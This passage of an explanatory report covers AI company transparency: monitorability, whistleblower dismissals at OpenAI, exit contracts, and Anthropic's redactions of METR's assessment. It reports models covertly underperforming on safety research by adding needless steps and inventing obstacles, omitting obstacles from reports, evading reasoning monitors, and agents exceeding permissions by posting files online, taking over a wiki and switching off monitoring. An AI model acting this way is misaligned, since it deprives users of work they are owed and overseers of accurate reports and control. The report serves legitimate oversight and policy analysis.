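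Publishing measurements of monitorability has not stopped it from declining. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring better in some tests, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released both models. The 2025 paper asked companies to weigh monitorability but set no level below which they should withhold a model.

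### OpenAI's report on covert underperformance

OpenAI staff helped reveal a more awkward problem in 2026, when researchers reported from 20 August that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and inventing technical obstacles. A project testing whether models sabotage work made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a detailed Chinese account of OpenAI's report.

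OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks to test whether the subject of the work affected how much of it Astra completed. The code in each pair did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation presented one task as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden completion criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the others. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

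OpenAI then removed some of the attempts to see what would close the six-point gap:

| Attempts left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning revealed a decision to hold back help | 4.7 |
| Also those with even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The gap nearly disappears only in the last step. This suggests that Astra's ethical doubts were connected with its poorer work, even when it neither refused nor mentioned holding back. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap also grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, where one of the automatic graders tended to favour covert underperformance in certain tests. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the growth. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives that did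 not appear in the written reasoning.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the report's finding that, in employees' ordinary use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capability requests. OpenAI treats the 0.25% figure as a possible lower bound, because Astra may also underperform when its reasoning contains no such decision, as it did in the paired tests. A team that used Astra to test a safeguard may therefore have concluded that an attack was impossible when the model had underperformed.

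The company published the report on 4 November, 76 days after the first observations and two months after it released the model. OpenAI had warned in the September system card that it would probably fail to catch a model that covertly underperformed. Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, had also said publicly that he was very worried Astra was covertly underperforming on safety tasks it disliked. His statement may have made it harder to keep the finding private, but OpenAI could equally have needed the time before publication for its experiments.

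Publication let outsiders dispute what the finding meant. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" thought Astra was just uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that a well-aligned model would tell the user. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the result as a reason for developers to back off. OpenAI said it was developing new tests and monitors for the problem and would adjust how it trains later models. But the later GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work.

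### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A company may also control what outside researchers publish about it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

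According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own conclusions depended on that material. According to METR's statement, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not clearly describe some of the removals.

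Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but only part of the reasoning behind it. For example, METR reported that it had seen no major obstacle likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of the possible obstacles, so an outside expert who disagrees cannot find where METR might have gone wrong. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

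Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still considering.

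Outsiders cannot tell whether material was removed for competitive or safety reasons, because the same facts would help a rival and speed up the field. Embarrassment is a less convincing explanation for most of the removals. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that the company was accelerating AI development, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for slower progress and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR also published its view that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, it would have removed those two statements first, provided its agreement with METR allowed it.

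METR's other work in 2026 involved much less secrecy. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, it could read five passages that the company had cut from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The heavy removals in November may therefore reflect the subject (the methods behind faster research) more than a general change in Anthropic's policy.

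### OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents

A research paper can wait for months, but the public may need to know about a dangerous incident much sooner. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had had about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by Nightingale found roughly 17,000 posts there and reconstructed the deleted pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their findings on 4 September.

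OpenAI officials had known about the wiki episode and decided not to disclose it, Reuters reported. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode did not clearly fit either category. OpenAI therefore had wide discretion over disclosure, and outsiders learned of the incident only because the agents left traces on a public website.

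On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers behaviour that conflicts with a model's instructions, goals or safety limits. Any employee may flag a case. Investigators then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether the incident affected anyone outside the company. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline.

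OpenAI staff can now formally propose a disclosure, but senior safety and alignment leaders decide what to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI's framework also leaves room to classify an awkward case as complex. The company has promised to lean towards transparency even when it is unsure how much an incident matters, and says it will work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria.

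OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In the oldest case, from October 2025, a model could not find a source it needed for a test, so it uploaded a file to a public website and tried to cite that. In another, agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them with one another by putting them on the internet. The public did not hear of the October case for nearly a year, so deadlines of six and 12 days would be a large improvement if OpenAI keeps to them. The company warned that the reports were individual examples and did not show how common such behaviour was.

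The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. OpenAI said in September that there was no industry-wide standard for disclosing such incidents.

### The legal risk of candour

California sued OpenAI two months after the company published the framework. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the whole community. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models and to give up profits from the practices he objects to. Mint reports that the state is also seeking penalties.

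Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites its early October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a study a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. His office says OpenAI has acknowledged the 80 or more losses of control at issue in the state's suit.

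Such statements help the state's case that OpenAI acted knowingly and misled the public. A published report can show what the company knew and when, and lawyers can compare it with the company's promises at the time. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements as evidence against it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state had singled the company out. He called its work since the Hugging Face break-in "extensive and transparent", and mentioned its technical reports, the independent reports, its stronger safeguards and the September framework. OpenAI says it has cooperated with the attorney general and will continue to.

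The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the true extent of the problem through a lack of transparency, and that his office says the company has not answered detailed questions about similar attacks. So the lawsuit does not simply punish openness. Silence would also have given OpenAI limited protection, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, outsiders found the wiki posts, and the state, which served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, can demand internal records.

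Even so, a company lawyer reviewing a safety paper can now point to a case in which a state used similar publications against the company that released them. The risk is greatest for findings that outsiders could not have made, such as Astra's poor work on safety research. In aviation, American law addresses this problem by barring plaintiffs in damages suits from using as evidence the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes. AI developers have no similar protection for the reports they publish about their own models, and granting it would take away evidence that people harmed by those models might need.

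## What speaking out can cost: exit contracts and dismissals

Researchers who leave an AI company must normally keep its secrets. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees who wanted to be sure of keeping equity they had already earned also had to promise never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public information, and never to disclose the promise.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

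OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which give the holder a share of the company's future profits. The units vested over several years, so a long-serving employee could have a lot of money at stake when they left.

OpenAI gave departing employees a separation letter and a bundle of legal documents, copies of which the news site Vox obtained in May 2024. Anyone with vested units had 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose those units. A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue, and employers often offer severance pay in exchange. OpenAI offered only the equity the person had already earned. Its release also included a non-disparagement clause banning criticism of the company.

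Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, wrote that the ban lasted for life and that a former employee would break the agreement just by acknowledging that it existed. Former employees could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign or if they signed and later spoke out.

The secrecy made the ban more effective. When a safety researcher left without comment, outsiders could not tell whether that person had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them. Colleagues still at OpenAI could not easily find out what they would have to sign, so they could not get legal advice early or negotiate while the company still needed them.

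Some people had far less than 60 days. Business Insider, citing Vox, reported that OpenAI gave some former employees seven days to sign and resisted when at least two asked for longer. The company told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is not long to find a lawyer who understands an unusual form of equity, and the word "could" did not make clear how serious the threat was.

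### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can). He refused to sign the non-disparagement clause, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked by refusing at about $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets.

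After Piper's first article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post in which he said he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then published documents that made his claim of ignorance harder to believe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. Altman may have been telling the truth, since executives sign many documents without reading them closely, but the threat was in the company's standard paperwork.

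OpenAI reversed its position within days. In a memo seen by CNBC and quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the ban on criticism and removed the clause from its standard departure papers. The promise covered Kokotajlo, who had spent several weeks believing he had given up most of his family's wealth.

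Publicity almost certainly caused the reversal, or at least sped it up. Kwon told staff that his team had found the problem about a month earlier, so OpenAI might eventually have changed the contracts anyway. But it had sent the documents for years without a public complaint, and it dropped the clause the week after outsiders read them. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign contributed because it left him free to say what he had been willing to lose.

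In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about a complaint they had filed with it. They alleged that the company's severance, nondisclosure and employment agreements illegally restricted what staff could tell the authorities. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, then wrote to OpenAI. The company answered that its policy protected reports to government and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The complaint raised a different danger from the one Vox had exposed, because a former employee who is free to criticise the company in a newspaper can still be afraid to give a regulator a confidential document.

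### What an uncertain threat costs

OpenAI's threat could silence people even if they thought the company probably wouldn't carry it out. Suppose a departing employee has $2 million in vested equity and sees a 10% chance of losing it by refusing to sign. Refusing then has an expected cost of $200,000. The employee bears this cost alone, while most of the benefit of a public warning goes to other people.

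The average understates the problem for someone who has little else. Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, which implies total wealth of roughly $2.35 million. Economists often assume that halving a person's wealth hurts equally however much they start with. On that assumption, someone in his position would pay up to $2.35 million × (1 − 0.15ᵖ) to be rid of the risk:

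| Chance of losing the equity | Expected loss | Most the person would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $407,000 |
| 25% | $500,000 | $889,000 |

The probabilities are invented, and nobody knows what departing employees believed. But even the 1% row shows a large sum to give up for the right to post an opinion. The threat also applied to everything a person said after signing. If each public criticism carried a 2% chance of cancellation, ten would carry a risk of about 18%.

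Altman's point that OpenAI never took back any equity is a weaker defence than it may appear, because a company never needs to carry out a threat that gets nearly everyone to sign and keep quiet.

Employees can also lose money by leaving early. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. Like anyone who quits before a vesting date, he gave up pay he had not yet earned, whereas OpenAI's contracts put at risk pay that people had already earned, and only if they refused to stay silent.

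### The four principles of the "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter to all companies building advanced AI. They asked the companies to protect staff who raise concerns internally or in public (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. No frontier developer appears to have adopted all four principles the letter set out.

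Under the letter's first principle, a company would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI had largely agreed to this two weeks before the letter came out. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. Meta, by contrast, has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. Google DeepMind and xAI have not published policies that show whether they follow the principle.

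The second principle calls for a way to report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic both have anonymous channels, but the reports go to people inside the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* confirms that staff may use existing routes to agencies including the SEC and California's attorney general. None of the companies is known to provide an anonymous line to independent experts. Anthropic's arrangement with METR lets staff talk to outsiders, though not anonymously.

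Third, the signatories wanted a culture of open criticism, in which staff may discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. It is hard to tell whether a company has adopted such a culture, but OpenAI has let staff criticize it very harshly. Shortly before his dismissal, Tomek Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

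The fourth principle, the most demanding, is that a company will not retaliate against employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Companies have good reason to resist this, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed, and a mistaken disclosure cannot be undone. OpenAI has claimed to offer such protection, but its written policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct. No other frontier developer is known to have accepted this principle in its contracts.

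### Two earlier dismissals

An exit contract can give departing employees a financial reason to stay silent, but it has little effect on someone who is willing to lose the money. Employees who are dismissed lose their salary, unvested equity and access to the work. Their reputation may also suffer if the employer accuses them of misconduct.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, citing The Information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Silicon did not specify what either man was accused of leaking.

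That June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a serious security incident, and that the company had reprimanded him for it. According to *OpenAI #8*, the company then looked for a reason to dismiss him. He said the leak was a brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, and that it contained nothing secret. OpenAI also objected that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders, including a think tank. He said such conversations were normal at the company, and that OpenAI told him outright that he would have received only a warning if he had not written to the board.

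Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the leak allegation was at best a pretext, and that he had seen no denial from OpenAI. The following month, an OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. Both sides agree that he gave a document to outsiders and took security concerns to the board, but they disagree about which of these led to his dismissal. OpenAI has not published the document.

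Outsiders have even less evidence for judging the case of Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led OpenAI's product policy team. She opposed "adult mode", a planned feature allowing adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and doubted that the company could keep such material away from children. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 for allegedly discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation absolutely false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at work. The alleged misconduct is unrelated to the product she opposed, so readers cannot judge the claim by checking whether her objections broke a rule. Only the evidence from the personnel investigation could show whether OpenAI was right, and it remains private.

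### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three of its best-known safety researchers. All three had helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to keep models' reasoning readable. A week later they published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In it they described their work at the company, answered the allegations they had heard and made three recommendations.

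Korbak had helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and had investigated why monitorability dropped in Astra and similar models. He was also the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked on the same investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. There she helped run the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" there, for deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance.

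#### The dispute over model designs

The dismissals followed a disagreement about new kinds of model that might reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. These details come from a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

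METR's investigation also caused friction. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team dealing with METR. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the records.

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he shared the worry about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called several employees to meetings and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. About a week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed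 them. Korbak said a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

#### The allegations and the researchers' answers

The most serious suspicion concerned the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages to him. All three researchers deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders. They say they had no motive to leak this story because it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, also denies being the source. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of supplying information for the article.

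The security team found on the phones that some of the researchers had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt and had set the messages to delete themselves. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders gave this as one reason for dismissing them. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had not approved Signal, but said its use was not the only reason. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. He may well be right that the practice is common, and deleting old messages does protect a conversation if someone steals the phone. But neither side can now use the deleted messages as evidence of what was said.

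By the researchers' account, OpenAI also objected to their dealings with safety organisations. Korbak said the company told him, only orally and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to KJZZ, Balesni said OpenAI complained in his exit call that he had spoken too much to such organisations, and implied that he had passed on intellectual property. In their letter, the researchers argue that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while Korbak was working on it. They also say Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

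OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier, and that IT had not done so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had no problem with the access itself. It may have objected to how often she read the messages or what she did with them. Wang says she did not share the contents of the sensitive email with anyone.

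Finally, the letter mentions a rumour about the sharing of a board-level memo. The researchers say OpenAI never raised the rumour with them, and that it rests on a mistaken assumption they had no chance to correct.

#### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI gave its fullest answer on 9 October, the day after the letter appeared. According to Financial Express, the company's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond the matters in the letter. They said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, including the three. They also promised to remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, which implies that they did not see these violations that way.

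OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that included several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). But it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. This is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account that the only reason OpenAI gave him was his communication with METR. Either the manager in that meeting gave him an incomplete reason, Korbak has reported it incompletely, or OpenAI has left the communication with METR out of its public explanation.

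In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni said that they had put safety above the company's near-term interests. Neither has produced a message or a witness showing that this was the motive.

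#### Three recommendations, and what followed

The researchers did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to do three things:

- Keep Altman's promise of 12 September to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.
- Preserve the monitorability of frontier models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it further as long as safety depends on it.
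- Publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with all the recommendations. Mowshowitz observed that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so its later conduct is better evidence. On the first recommendation, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including METR. These agreements address the researchers' worst fear, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its own arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access. On the second recommendation, OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which evades monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

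The November agreements also partly meet the third request by setting terms for conversations between staff and evaluators. The terms are restrictive, requiring that OpenAI know in advance about any substantive conversation between Apollo Research's evaluators and an employee who is not on an approved list. Employees on the list now have more certainty than Korbak had about what is allowed, but those who are not on it, or who want to talk to a safety organisation with no contract, still have to guess.

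On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent him 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

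The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned OpenAI executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's own accounts of the break-in do not mention the warning. If the report is correct, staff saw the danger and OpenAI's leaders rejected their warning for commercial reasons, but it does not show that either employee suffered for speaking up.

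### The chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because they have seen others punished. The three researchers said in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that some now feared talking to outside groups and raising safety concerns. Wang wrote that any employee who did either could be next "without being told why".

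Uncertainty about the reasons for the dismissals probably makes them a stronger deterrent. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed someone for sending a model's design to a competitor, colleagues would know what to avoid. When they know only that three people who often talked to outsiders broke some rule about information, the cautious course is to talk to outsiders less. Employees could become more cautious in this way even if OpenAI was entirely justified. The effect may also reach people who have done nothing risky, because a researcher deciding whether to report a worrying test result cannot be sure that doing so is allowed.

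The evidence that dismissals silence other employees is thin. It comes mostly from what the dismissed researchers heard from friends, and employees who have stopped speaking out are unlikely to say so in surveys. Some evidence suggests the silence is not complete, since staff fears about unreleased models still reached the reporter Mills in November, though only through anonymous sources. If dismissals make employees less willing to talk to evaluators under agreed rules, but no less willing to talk to journalists in secret, evaluators will know less and the company's secrets will be no safer.

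### Why a breach and a pretext look alike

A pretext is a reason that an employer gives to hide the real one. Employers with a pretext and employers with a genuine breach have similar grounds for saying little. Both may fear a lawsuit, can cite the employee's privacy, and may be unable to describe the information without revealing it. If, for example, 90% of employers with a genuine breach and 95% of those with a pretext would refuse to give details, an observer who first thought the two explanations equally likely would put the chance of a pretext at only 51% after a refusal.

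The timing also doesn't settle whether the dismissals were retaliation. Critics note that OpenAI dismissed the three while they were pressing it on monitorability and outside access. But the same work required them to discuss sensitive subjects with outsiders, which gave them many more chances to break rules on sharing information than an engineer who talks only to colleagues. Even fair enforcement would therefore affect safety researchers most. OpenAI also had reason to worry about its secrets. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging the company's meetings.

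OpenAI may also have enforced a real rule selectively. If many people at a company use unapproved messaging apps, a search of almost anyone's phone will turn up a violation. Selective enforcement would show in how OpenAI treated employees who did the same thing but had not criticised the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that security staff interviewed others in the leak investigation, and OpenAI has announced no other dismissals from it. If some of those people had also used Signal with outsiders, OpenAI may have treated its critics more harshly. Or the three may have done something worse, as OpenAI suggests. Both explanations can be partly true, because an employer may punish a real offence that it would have forgiven in a less troublesome employee.

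OpenAI's history makes some observers less willing to trust its explanations. Girish Sastry, a former employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the company had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. The exit agreements are a fair reason for suspicion, since the company used equity to keep people quiet and its chief executive said he did not know. But they are not evidence about what was on three phones in September 2026. A string of disputed dismissals also does not prove a pattern of retaliation, because observers tend to forget the critics a company kept.

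The public record does not show what information the three mishandled, if any, or who leaked the story about Astra. It also does not show how clear OpenAI's rules on outside contact were in August, who decided to dismiss the three, or whether that person had been a target of their criticism. On the available evidence, the researchers' answers are more specific than OpenAI's allegations, and people with access to the records can check those answers. That counts in the researchers' favour, but they chose which allegations to answer, and OpenAI says there are others.

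### What would make such disputes easier to judge

Written reasons would help and have few drawbacks. If OpenAI told each dismissed employee in writing which rule they were accused of breaking, how and when, the employee could respond and decide whether to publish the reasons. Privacy is a poor argument against this, because the privacy at stake is the employee's own, and Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. OpenAI could leave out details that would reveal secrets or expose other staff. It would lose the freedom to change its explanation later, which is one reason employers' lawyers advise saying little.

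An independent reviewer could check for selective enforcement if given access to material outsiders cannot see: the investigation's files, the rules as they stood at the time, and the cases of employees who did similar things and kept their jobs. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could appoint the reviewer, since it does not report to the executives who made the decision. Formal independence is not enough, however. After Altman's brief removal in November 2023, an outside investigation found that his conduct did not require his dismissal, but employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer.

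Clear rules on contact with evaluators would prevent some disputes. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models, so an employee can assume that any other subject is allowed. OpenAI's terms with Apollo require an employee to get approval before the conversation starts, which protects secrets better but lets the company know who wants to talk. Under either system, the company should also name an approved messaging service that keeps a record. If Korbak and Balesni had used one to write to Greenblatt, an investigator could have read the messages and either confirmed the breach or cleared the two of them.

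## Legal protection for employees who report danger

In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. A whistleblower law forbids dismissing an employee for making a certain kind of report, which lawyers call a protected disclosure. No federal whistleblower law covers private companies in general. Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and the states have added their own laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. An employee of a frontier developer therefore has to work out which of several laws applies, preferably before making a report.

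### The parts of a whistleblower law

An employee can meet most of a law's conditions and still have no protection because they held the wrong job or told the wrong person. The main differences between laws are these:

| Part of the law | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees with certain duties | All staff, contractors and former staff |
| What they may report | Violations of law | Serious dangers as well |
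| Whom they may tell | One government agency | Agencies, managers and legislators, sometimes the press |
| What they must believe | That the facts meet a high threshold of harm | That there is a violation or danger, on reasonable grounds |
| What counts as retaliation | Dismissal or demotion | Any penalty or threat, even after the person has left |
| Who must prove what | The employee proves that the report caused the dismissal | The employer proves that it would have dismissed them anyway |
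| Remedies | Lost pay | The job back, extra pay and legal costs |

Few laws require the employee to be right about the danger. Most require a reasonable belief, meaning that someone with the same knowledge and experience could have reached the same conclusion. Some require only good faith, which an honest employee can meet even with weak evidence.

The rule on proof often decides the case, because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. California and several federal laws use a two-step test. First, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if there were other reasons. A dismissal soon after the report may be enough to suggest this connection. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

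Suppose a researcher warned managers about a model and also broke a rule on messaging apps. The company persuades the court that there is a 60% chance it would have dismissed anyone who broke that rule. That would meet the ordinary standard of proof, but the company needs clear and convincing evidence, so it loses. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that an employee suing under the state's general whistleblower law does not have to show that the employer's stated reason was false.

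This test would make disputes like the one over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals easier to resolve, because the company would have to produce its files or risk losing the case. But the test applies only to someone who made a protected disclosure. None of the American laws and bills described below protects a report to an outside evaluator such as METR.

### Dangers that break no law

The Institute for Law & AI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for AI staff, since most frontier developers are headquartered in the state. The section forbids employers to punish anyone for reporting a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation to the government or inside the company.

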